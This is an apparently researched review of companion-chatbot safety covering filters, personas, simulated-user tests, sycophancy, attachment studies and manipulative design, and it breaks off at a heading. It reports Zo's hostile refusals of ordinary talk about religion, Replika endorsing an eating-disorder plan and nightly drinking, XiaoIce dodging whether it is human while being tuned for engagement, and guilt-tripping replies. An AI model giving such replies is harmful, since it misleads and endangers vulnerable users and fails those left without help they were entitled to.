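The researchers compared CompanionGuard with three general models and with smaller models built as filters, using 528 unsafe examples and 329 safe ones. The table shows both missed unsafe replies and safe replies wrongly flagged. For the other filters, these figures are derived from the accuracy and F1 scores the researchers published. F1 combines the share of unsafe replies caught with the share of flags that are correct.

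| Filter | Unsafe examples missed | Safe examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionGuard | 26% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 54% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 84% | 3% |

None of the models did well at both catching harmful replies and allowing safe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all the harmful replies but also flagged most of the safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 rarely flagged safe replies but missed most of the harmful ones. CompanionGuard did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on both measures, but compared with each of the other four models, it did better on one measure and worse on the other.

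These error rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The safe examples come from conversations that were about to go wrong, with a simulated user pushing hard. A "safe" label also meant only that the companion had avoided the one harm being tested, so a filter checking for all 13 kinds may sometimes have correctly flagged a different one.

Liao and colleagues also tried CompanionGuard on 1,391 real conversations. Their scores imply that it missed about 68% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 8% of the rest. At those rates, it would catch 158 harmful messages among the 100,000 in the hypothetical example and wrongly block around 8,300 others. Ordinary chats may be easier to judge than these, since people tend to publish unusual ones. Even so, CompanionGuard seems better suited to choosing conversations for a person to review than to blocking replies by itself.

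Deciding what to count as harm is also difficult. One of the 13 categories is infidelity, which includes a companion declaring love for somebody else during an established romance with the user. That could hurt someone who thinks of the companion as a partner, but it would be part of the plot for someone writing a love triangle.

### Refusal from a friend

A rebuff from Zo could feel like a personal judgment in a way that a failed web search does not. Microsoft advertised Zo as a friend, the bot wrote in the voice of a teenage girl, and it often rebuffed people who had just confided something. Quartz imagined a girl who tells Zo that classmates bully her for wearing a hijab and gets a sneer in return. She might take the reply as the opinion of someone she trusted and conclude that her religion is a shameful subject. If she turned to Zo because she had nobody else to tell, she may also be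 less able to try elsewhere than someone whose search failed.

The argument is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin and mostly self-reported. When 404 Media asked Character.AI users whether the changes in their bots had distressed them, one called the filter boring and frustrating but said it had not affected their mental health. The 28-year-old said much the same and mentioned other hobbies, though she could see how others might suffer. Both used the site for stories, which may make refusals less upsetting. Many Replika users reported much greater distress when their companions began to reject them in 2023, but they had also lost part of an established relationship, so their reaction doesn't show the effect of a single refusal.

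An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same refusal from a companion and from a search tool, then comparing how they felt and whether they would raise the subject again. It should also vary the wording, because much of the harm in Zo's case may have come from its rudeness. Microsoft could have kept every word on its blocklist and still had Zo tell the bullied user that it was sorry, wasn't good at discussing religion, and would like to hear what happened.

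### The case for blunt blocking

Word lists have survived because they cost almost nothing to run, even on millions of messages a day, and need no training data. An engineer can also add a word within minutes of an attack and know exactly which messages the new entry will stop. Anyone who can read the list can check it, which is not true of a neural network.

Lists are also easy to correct. Soon after Quartz asked Microsoft about Zo, the bot reacted less harshly to some words, but it still left the conversation if the user kept mentioning "Jews" or "Arabs".

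Blocklists are most useful when they are short and apply to what the bot writes. A companion has very few good reasons to use a racial slur, so blocking one rarely prevents a useful reply. Blocking the name of a religion in users' messages disrupts far more legitimate conversation, and it gives little protection against determined trolls, who can change the spelling or avoid the word, as Lee Luda's users did. Predictability also helps the engineers more than the users, who can't see the list and discover what is on it only when a message triggers a hostile reply.

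Companies can respond to abuse without blocking a subject. Automat, a firm that made chatbots for businesses, trained what it called troll models to distinguish angry customers with real complaints from people who were swearing for fun. Its bots answered people swearing for fun with a stern, expressionless emoji. The firm's chief executive told Quartz that this worked really well, but gave no error rates.

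## Persona design as a guardrail and as a risk

A persona can keep a chatbot from saying objectionable things without a list of banned subjects. It affects every reply, while a word filter acts only when a listed term appears. A cruel joke would be out of character for a kind, modest teenager, whatever its wording. Such a persona can also deflect an awkward question as a person might, by teasing or changing the subject.

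### XiaoIce's persona

To design XiaoIce's persona for the Chinese messaging app WeChat, Microsoft collected conversations between millions of people. According to Zhou and colleagues, the company labelled each person "desired" or not, depending on whether their messages contained swearing, bullying or inappropriate requests. Most of the "desired" users were young women, so Microsoft made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny, and who was very knowledgeable but didn't show off.

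This reasoning has gaps. Most polite users may have been young women only because most users were young women. A character modelled on polite people also doesn't necessarily make others polite to it. Lee Luda had a similar persona, and users still sexually abused it.

The persona entered the software as a set of labels. At each turn, the program described the user in one set (mood, opinion, age, interests) and the reply it wanted in another, which always included XiaoIce's own profile. In one example, a 25-year-old salesman asks whether XiaoIce really likes a certain singer that much. The labels for the reply specify a happy 18-year-old girl with a positive opinion, and XiaoIce answers, "Why not?" The neural network that composed new replies combined the two sets into a single list of numbers, v:

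v = σ(W₁u + W₂x)

Here, u describes the user, x describes the intended reply, W₁ and W₂ are weights learned from past conversations, and σ converts each result to a number between 0 and 1. The network used v to choose every word, which kept the character consistent. A similar network without a persona gave its age as 16 and then as 18. XiaoIce always gave its age as 18, and when someone asked whether it had been 18 last year, it replied that it had wished to stay 18 forever.

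XiaoIce could also refuse questions gracefully, where Zo might have insulted the user and left. When a user asked whether it had ever been in love, XiaoIce called him by a pet name and said that was a secret. It still didn't answer when he protested that he had shared his own secrets.

A separate program, the topic manager, decided when to change the subject. It looked for signs that a chat was flagging: XiaoIce had fallen back on a stock line, its reply added nothing new, or the user was sending messages like "OK" and "go on". It then chose a new topic that suited the conversation and the user's interests. None of these signs related to danger. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the user complains of boredom and says he is going to bed, and XiaoIce keeps him talking by bringing up a song. Changing the subject helped XiaoIce keep users who were about to leave, as well as avoid awkward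 questions.

### The engagement target

Microsoft designed XiaoIce to maximise conversation-turns per session, or CPS. A turn is a message from the user and the chatbot's reply, so

CPS = total number of turns / number of sessions.

The average rose from 5 to 23 in a little over two years and then stayed there while the audience grew.

| Version of XiaoIce | Average CPS | Subscribed users |
|---|---|---|
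| May 2014 | 5 | 2.9 million |
| July 2014 | 7 | 5 million |
| August 2015 | 19 | 20 million |
| August 2016 | 23 | 150 million |
| August 2017 | 23 | 500 million |
| July 2018 | 23 | 660 million |

For comparison, Microsoft's own user study found an average of 9 turns in conversations between people.

Zhou and colleagues relied on averaging chat length over months to expose tricks that lengthen one chat but drive people away, such as replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?" This works for tricks that annoy people, but not for anything that brings them back against their own interests, since a user who has come to depend on XiaoIce can raise the average for months.

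The XiaoIce team warned that XiaoIce had a "perfect" personality that no real person could match, and that users might become addicted after chatting with it for a very long time. They wrote that users should never be confused about whether they were talking to a machine, and that XiaoIce should help people connect with one another. They also thought it should overrule users who were harming themselves, for instance by making them take a break.

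But XiaoIce doesn't follow this advice in the sample conversation that opens their paper. When a user asks whether it is human, it tells him he will find out by chatting more. When he asks whether it is an AI chatbot, it replies, "So what? I won't be indifferent to you". Seven weeks later it says it would like to do everything for him. Zhou and colleagues present the conversation as evidence of an emotional connection. CPS gave the engineers a reason to encourage such replies and none to prevent them.

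### Characters written by users

Microsoft could settle on one persona and discard stored replies that didn't fit it. Character.AI let its users write the personas, and they have created more than 10 million characters, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). These include imitations of public figures, therapists and trip planners. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (2023) describes how creators on Chai, a rival app, pick keywords such as "bubbly", add a name and a picture, and publish the character for others to talk to.

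A persona stops working as a guardrail if its author wants it to misbehave. One parent interviewed for *Exploring Parent-Child Perceptions on Safety in Generative AI* (2024) had a child who made a racist chatbot that commented on Anne Frank and Hitler, then showed it to friends for fun. The description of such a persona pushes the model toward abuse, which the company has to prevent by other means, such as filters and further training. Outsiders also can't check much of this material. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) covers a large share of the site's public characters, but not the private ones or how people use either kind.

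Pleasant characters can also weaken a model's safeguards. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), researchers trained small language models to play roles. Training raised Llama 3 8B's role-play score from 21.5 to 27.6, but its average score on three safety tests fell from 95.1 to 83.3. The trained models failed to refuse harmful requests both when playing the physicist Stephen Hawking and when playing Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*. Role-play may not be the whole cause, because other kinds of further training can also weaken a model's refusals.

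### Tests on Replika and Character.AI

Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, used nine simulated users to test how companions respond to vulnerable people. Eight had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of relationships. Language models drafted the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the users. Another program checked each line before sending it and had Gemini rewrite any that strayed from the character or the scenario.

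Each simulated user had 40 introductory exchanges with the companion, then went through a series of scenarios of up to 15 exchanges each. The researchers wrote 25 scenarios, four for each of the five kinds of user and five for all users, such as being tempted to leave a partner for the chatbot. GPT-5 then classified the companion's replies and rated each one as harmful if it encouraged or normalised something dangerous.

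Character.AI users can choose characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend". The researchers avoided these and used two neutral characters, a boyfriend and a girlfriend, but more than a third of the replies were still harmful.

| | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 1,674 | 1,586 |
| Harmful replies | 15.2% | 35.7% |
| Harmful share of supportive replies to a risky intention | 71.8% | 60.3% |
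| Harmful share of supportive replies to a harmful belief | 13.8% | 34.6% |

"Supportive" replies here are ones that sympathise with the user, validate their feelings or echo what they have just written. A risky intention is a plan or request to do something dangerous.

Uncritical agreement caused most of the harm, and hostility caused very little. About 91% of Replika's replies were supportive, and only 1.4% refused something or set a limit. When a simulated user with an eating disorder asked for help eating nothing the next day, Replika praised the user's self-awareness and promised support "no matter what". It told another simulated user, who drank every night to cope with flashbacks, "I'll support you and help you keep this going."

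Replika did worst when a dangerous act could pass for discipline or coping, and it seems to have done better when the danger was obvious. In the scenario about extreme exercise after eating, 62.5% of its replies were harmful, compared with none in the scenario about active suicidal thoughts.

The researchers' breakdown of Replika's replies implies that about 15% of the supportive ones were harmful, compared with about 1% of the others. But this comparison is partly circular, because a reply that encourages a dangerous plan will nearly always count as supportive, and one that refuses to help will rarely count as harmful. The harmful replies were usually friendly, but the figures don't show that friendliness caused the harm.

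*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapist, a bully and a best friend character on Character.AI. Simulated users in a suicidal crisis had 120 conversations with each. A language model judge found at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 92.5% of conversations with the therapist, 86.7% with the bully and 85.0% with the best friend. One character of each kind is too few to show that therapist characters are worse than bullies, but a reassuring label evidently offered little protection. When the simulated users had moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan, the companions tested, which included Replika, shamed them less often but endorsed their harmful beliefs more often.

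### The limits of simulated users

These percentages don't show how often real people receive harmful replies. Juneja and Lomidze chose Gemini to simulate the user partly because it rarely broke off a dark conversation to give a safety warning, and their checking program kept steering it back to the scenario. A real person might hesitate, change the subject or close the app. The tests also can't show whether a bad reply would change a person's behavior, because a simulated user can't be hurt.

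The automated judgments add more uncertainty. GPT-5's judgments differed from the human researchers' on about 13% of the 250 Replika exchanges they checked, a rate almost as high as Replika's overall rate of harm. Small differences between scenarios are therefore unreliable. But the gap between Replika and Character.AI is large, and simulation lets researchers put the same dangerous request to both companions without endangering anyone.

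### Role-play with real users

For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a site modelled on Character.AI, with characters based on 500 of its most popular ones. In the study, 102 adults in Australia chatted with the characters for a week and reported their moods by choosing emojis.

People's moods generally improved while they talked to chatbots playing mentors and supportive friends, including among those who began the study depressed, lonely or anxious. Romantic companions had less consistent effects. In the most distressed group, mood fell slightly during romantic chats, though this may have been due to chance. Participants picked their own characters, so the differences may partly reflect who wants a romantic companion and when.

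The characters rarely refused violent content. When one participant described cutting up an enemy, a chatbot playing a villain from a Japanese comic encouraged them. This may have been harmless fiction, since the participants with the fewest mental health problems had the highest share of exchanges flagged as risky (24%, compared with 6% to 12% in the other groups). But when another participant asked a chatbot playing Walter White, the drug manufacturer in the television series *Breaking Bad*, whether he would prefer death or prison, it chose death. That answer suits the character, but the system couldn't tell whether the participant was only playing.

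The characters did refuse explicit sexual requests, usually with a joke that kept them in role, much as XiaoIce had refused to discuss its love life. Some participants' moods dropped afterward, in one case from 5 to 3 on the emoji scale. Mood changes seemed to depend more on whether people got what they wanted than on whether the content was risky. A company that judged its characters by users' immediate mood could therefore count a sensible refusal as a failure. Deng and colleagues recommend that developers test their models with many different personas, since most safety tests use only a few standard ones, such as a helpful assistant.

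### Warmth, agreement and claimed feelings

Warmth and safety can seem to conflict in companion chatbots. People use them for warmth, but protecting users sometimes means contradicting or refusing them. If this feels cold and drives users away, a company can make its chatbot safer only by making it less appealing.

This argument treats warmth, agreement and claimed feelings as one thing, though a designer can vary them separately. Warmth is a patient, interested and sympathetic tone. Agreement means endorsing what the user believes or plans. Claimed feelings are statements that the chatbot loves, misses or needs the user. Suppose a user writes that they are going to stop seeing their friends. "That sounds like a painful week" is warm, "You're right, they don't deserve you" expresses agreement, and "I love you more than they do" claims a feeling. A companion could give the first reply and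 still argue against the plan.

The best evidence for a conflict comes from *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers rewrote the replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, and trained five language models on the results. They then asked the models factual and medical questions and tested whether the models would promote conspiracy theories. The warmer models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Warmth training therefore increased sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users even when doing so is untruthful or against the users' interests.

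When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, the models made at most slightly more errors than before and sometimes far fewer, so training in itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models still refused openly harmful requests, which fits with Replika's better replies when the danger was obvious. A model can keep refusing plainly dangerous requests and still become more likely to accept a mistaken belief from someone who is upset.

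Other results suggest that a warm tone is not dangerous in itself. An automatic emotion classifier labeled 15% of Character.AI's replies as caring, compared with 21% of Replika's, yet Character.AI's replies were more than twice as likely to be harmful. Replika's refusals were more often caring than its supportive replies, though there were only 23 refusals. Liao, Lim and colleagues found that general assistants listened without judgment more often than companions did when users expressed suicidal thoughts, and that they behaved harmfully less often overall.

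None of these comparisons changed warmth alone, so each is weak evidence. Together with the training experiment, they suggest that agreement is the main source of the harm, and that warmth is a risk mostly because warmer models tend to agree more. Developers who make a model friendlier therefore need to check whether it has also become more willing to endorse false beliefs and bad plans. Assistants have this problem too, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Developers could also train models on replies that disagree kindly, to see whether the models can then be warm without agreeing more.

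There is much less evidence on claimed feelings, because none of these studies varied whether the chatbot claimed to have any. But some of Replika's harmful replies depended on its role as a partner. It told a depressed user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." When another user felt torn between Replika and a real partner, it asked whether choosing Replika might lead to something better. A companion could say such things without endorsing any false belief, and the harm might be that the user gradually sees less of other people. A test that judges one reply at a time, as a filter does, could easily pass a companion that told a lonely user every evening how much it had missed them.

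## Emotional attachment and dependence

Attachment is what someone feels for a chatbot, while dependence is about how chatting affects the rest of their life and whether they can cut down. Someone can be very fond of a companion and still go a week without it, or stay up every night talking to a series of chatbot characters without caring about any of them.

### Three users

Suppose a widower talks to a companion chatbot every night and would grieve if it disappeared. He has been seeing his friends more often since he started. He is attached, but nothing here suggests dependence, because nightly use is not a problem in itself.

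If a student sleeps less and cancels plans so that she can keep chatting, her use is harming her daily life. If she has also tried to cut down and failed, she is dependent, even if she has no particular affection for the character. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers and companion chatbots, similarly judges dependence by what becomes secondary to the chatbot, and quotes a user who was "giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people".

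The hardest case is a man who is content to have a chatbot as his only confidant. If he stopped confiding in his sister after installing the app, it has probably replaced her, but if he had nobody before, it has replaced no one. He may not know whether he could cut down, because he has never wanted to.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) counts a companion as harmful if the user is worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. By this standard, the man could be content with his chatbot and still be harmed by it if a more responsibly designed one would have encouraged him to ring his sister. Some people in his position are less content. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad while confiding in an AI because it reminded them that they had no one else.

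### How researchers measure the two

Researchers mostly measure attachment with questionnaires. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked participants each week how sad they felt when their conversations with the chatbot ended. They also asked whether participants felt understood, relied on the chatbot between chats and were comfortable telling it personal things. Because these answers can be unreliable, the researchers also tested behaviour by letting participants choose at the end of the study whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot or leave.

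*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured "emotional dependence" and "problematic use" on separate scales. The emotional dependence scale covers distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot. Despite its name, it mostly captures attachment, since a person can miss a chatbot badly without losing sleep or friends over it. The problematic use scale covers compulsive use with bad consequences, which is much closer to dependence.

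Other questionnaires also blur the distinction between attachment and dependence. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) lists both "I regard this AI as my emotional companion" and "I am deeply emotionally dependent on interacting with the AI" under the heading of emotional dependence. A user could agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, so a high score on such a scale doesn't establish that someone has a problem.

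Companies can see from their logs how long and how late a person chats, but not what plans that person cancelled, so the widower and the student could look much the same to them.

### Relief after a conversation

People often feel better immediately after talking to a companion chatbot. In experiments for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues found that a conversation with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as one with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long experiment, participants continued to feel less lonely after their daily chats. Feeling heard explained more of the benefit than the chatbot's conversational skill did.

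Feeling relief after each chat with a chatbot doesn't necessarily make someone less lonely overall. Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted another new student they had never met, some talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student, and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups. The chatbot group's small improvement might therefore have happened without the chatbot.

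The chatbot Sam put students in a better mood than journaling did, and it expressed more empathy than the human partners. But UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were more likely to offer care in return to a person. Li suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they matter to someone else, which a chatbot can't offer. The researchers did not test this explanation directly. They also pointed out that students have plenty of chances to meet people, so a chatbot might do more for an isolated elderly person.

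*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024) contains the most striking claim of benefit. In its survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 (3%) credited the app with halting their suicidal thoughts. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened to those students without Replika. It also covered only people who had used the app for more than a month, which excluded any students who felt worse and deleted it sooner.

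### Trials lasting several weeks

The strongest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who varied how hard a chatbot tried to form a relationship. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that made the replies of the model Llama 3.1 70B more or less relationship-seeking. They then added a multiple of the pattern while the model was writing:

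h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and acted as if it was invested in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. This method let the researchers change the dose in even steps, and participants could not undo the steering by telling the chatbot to behave differently.

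The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five doses. Participants chatted for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal and emotional subjects or about politics, and 89% finished. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The first five outcomes use scales from 0 to 100, and the two health outcomes are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another.

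| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

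A relationship-seeking manner increased attachment without making people measurably better or worse off. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health was −0.05 to +0.05 SD, so any average effect over a month was probably very small.

The pattern over time is more worrying. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and in an addiction the wanting can persist after the liking fades. Participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over time, they also felt less understood and sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

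About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers called a sign of dependency forming. They expressed the added risk as a number needed to harm (NNH), meaning how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

The pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking chatbots than with relationship-avoiding ones, or about one additional person for every 23 who used the relationship-seeking version. The difference was about 9 points, or one additional person for every 11, between relationship-seeking chatbots that discussed emotional subjects and relationship-avoiding ones that discussed politics.

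These people weren't necessarily dependent, because the classification used only their ratings of sadness and enjoyment, not whether they had lost sleep, neglected friends or tried to stop. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access to the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that something was ending. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, and people who had chatted for a month were twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study who had chatted only once.

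Attachment was strongest when the chatbot was moderately warm, at around λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, many people seem to have found it overbearing. Making an overbearing companion less affectionate, an obvious guardrail, could therefore make users more attached to it. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was at about λ = 0.28, where a little more warmth would increase attachment.

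Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users who had used ChatGPT a similar amount, but these advantages faded among people who talked for longer.

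The trial's best-known finding is that heavier users were lonelier, socialised less and scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The associations were small, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence. More importantly, participants chose how long to chat. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and chatted more as a result. Even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who spend whole evenings with a companion.

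The randomized comparisons in Fang and colleagues' trial are more reliable, but their results are not always what one might expect. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, yet less emotionally dependent. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased people's reliance on the chatbot, but the comparison was with conversations about politics. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who could talk about anything may have chosen the subjects on which they most wanted help or company.

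In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The trial was too small to rule out modest effects, but it suggests that most people who are given a companion chatbot don't become dependent on it within three weeks.

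### People who choose companions

People who seek out a companion may react differently from people whom researchers pay to try one. Laestadius and colleagues read 582 Reddit posts about mental health, written by Replika users between 2017 and 2021. They found a kind of emotional dependence in which users believed that Replika had its own needs and feelings and that they had to look after it. Some felt guilty about leaving it alone or deleting it. A loneliness scale would not detect this dependence, which can occur in people who aren't especially lonely. The posts show that such harm occurs, but they don't show how often.

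Yuan and colleagues compared Reddit users who took up AI companions with similar users who did not. They subtracted the change in the comparison group's language from the change in the companion users' language, to remove trends that affected everyone. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results: several kinds of distressed language increased among companion users, yet in interviews, users described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations. Both findings could be true. The method can also mislead, because people may take up a companion just as their lives are getting worse, and the same may not be true of the comparison users.

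Loneliness may be both a cause and a result of chatbot use. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They report in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) that people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more emotionally isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions and warned against calling them a spiral, since something else in people's lives could be driving both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

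Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who used chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. Multiplying the two associations gives the size of this path:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

If one user's chatbot use was one standard deviation (SD) more intense than another's, the model predicted that the first user's wellbeing would be only about 0.02 SD lower because of reduced contact with people. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with people at the same time, so it can't show which changed first. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered it, and those who had become either very unhappy or bored with the app may have been the least likely to reply.

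### Averages and vulnerable people

These studies seem to conflict largely because they measured different things at different times. De Freitas and colleagues found that a companion can relieve loneliness for an hour, while the UBC students' loneliness was unchanged after two weeks. Surveys of existing users complicate the comparison further because they compare people who already differed before they opened the app.

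An average effect close to zero can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose that a month with a chatbot made 2% of users worse off by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest. Among a million users, 20,000 would be harmed, but the average would fall by only 0.02 × 1 = 0.02 SD, well within the range that Kirk and colleagues could not exclude. Similarly, if a companion did stop 3% of its users from thinking about suicide, a trial that measured average loneliness could easily miss that benefit.

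People with few other relationships may be most at risk. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes research that found lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. But isolated people also have the most to gain if a companion helps them, and a survey can't separate harm caused by a companion from unhappiness that led people to use one. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who had used companion chatbots before became more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, perhaps because they kept habits they had formed with those chatbots.

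Simulated users offer another way to study people at risk. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 432 relationships, each lasting 30 days with up to seven exchanges a day. One language model played users aged from early childhood to 29, and one of six others played each companion. Software updated each user's psychological state nightly, and an automated judge scored the companion's behaviour from 0 (least safe) to 4.

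Companions scored about 2.8 on handling emotional dependence, compared with more than 3.1 on preventing dangerous behaviour. They did worst with young adults, scoring 1.9 for encouraging independence and 2.1 for helping the user connect with other people. This fits the shorter tests, in which Replika rarely set a limit.

The simulation is less convincing as evidence that companions become more harmful over time. Shen and colleagues found that by day 30, between 37.5% and 55.6% of relationships, depending on the model, had an average score at or above that of the first day, and they concluded that short tests overestimate safety. But if scores varied at random around a steady level, roughly half of the relationships would still end up below their first-day score. The simulated users also changed only in ways that the researchers' software allowed. Like other simulations, the study can identify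 replies that might encourage dependence but can't show that anyone would become dependent.

### From attachment to harm

Many warnings about companions assume that attachment leads to harm. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Regular conversation with a warm chatbot makes some people attached to it.
2. Attachment makes them want to spend more time with it, even when they enjoy it less.
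3. They take this time from other people, sleep or work.
4. Losing these things leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The evidence that people become attached is strong. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) relates this to attachment theory, according to which people bond with those who seem safe and reliable. A chatbot is available at any hour and never gets annoyed at hearing from someone again. Kirk and colleagues also showed experimentally that a chatbot's relationship-seeking manner increases attachment and the wish for more AI companionship. But they measured what people said they wanted, and people don't always act on such wishes, as Replika's poor performance against word games illustrates.

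The main question is whether time with a chatbot replaces time with people. A widower who talks to his companion after his friends have gone home loses very little, but a student who talks to hers instead of going out may lose a great deal. The evidence that companion chatbots displace time with people comes mainly from surveys, which can't establish what users would otherwise have done with the time.

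In an experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely, by about 0.10 SD, but their general wellbeing did not improve. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Participants knew which group they were in, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (26% against 14%), so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

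Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so few were likely to have been attached to it. The result supports the claim that chatbots displace human contact but weakens the case that attachment is the cause. For example, someone with no attachment to a chatbot may still ask it for a recipe instead of phoning their mother.

The usual reply is that people often form one-sided or unusual attachments. They grieve for dogs, reread novels to be with the characters, and talk to a dead husband or wife at the graveside. None of this is a disorder in itself, and much of it helps people cope. Attachment to a chatbot may be similar. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey that linked such attachment to both higher wellbeing and a less clear sense of self, so not all the correlations suggest harm.

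This reply rebuts the idea that loving a chatbot is unhealthy in itself, but it does not show that companions are as safe as dogs or novels. A novel ends and a dog needs to go outside, but a chatbot can continue the conversation indefinitely, and the company that owns it may earn more if the user stays. Knox and colleagues compare some companion design to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. The student who wants another hour of chat but also wants to be asleep by midnight is in the same position. She would have this problem even if she felt nothing for the character, so a guardrail that made the chatbot colder might do little for her and deprive the widower of something he values.

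## Chatbots that manipulate their users

Suppose a student who wants to be asleep by midnight types "good night" to a companion chatbot at 11:55. The chatbot could answer "Sleep well, I enjoyed this", which is warm and lets her go. If it points out that the story they are writing has only one scene left, it is persuading her, because it gives her a true reason to weigh against her sleep. If she mentions skipping her morning lecture and it calls this a great idea, it is being sycophantic. The reply "You're leaving already? I'll be so lonely" is manipulative, because the program won't be waiting for her overnight and the reply works only if she feels guilty about a harm that won't happen.

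Manipulative design is chatbot behaviour that uses guilt, fear or affection to get users to keep chatting, spend money or disclose personal information. It is one kind of dark pattern, the designers' term for a feature that steers people against their own interests. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 dark patterns that could occur in companions and assistants, including accounts that are hard to delete and chatbots that pretend to be vulnerable. They argue that these patterns can influence even people who know they are talking to a machine.

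### Whether a program can manipulate anyone

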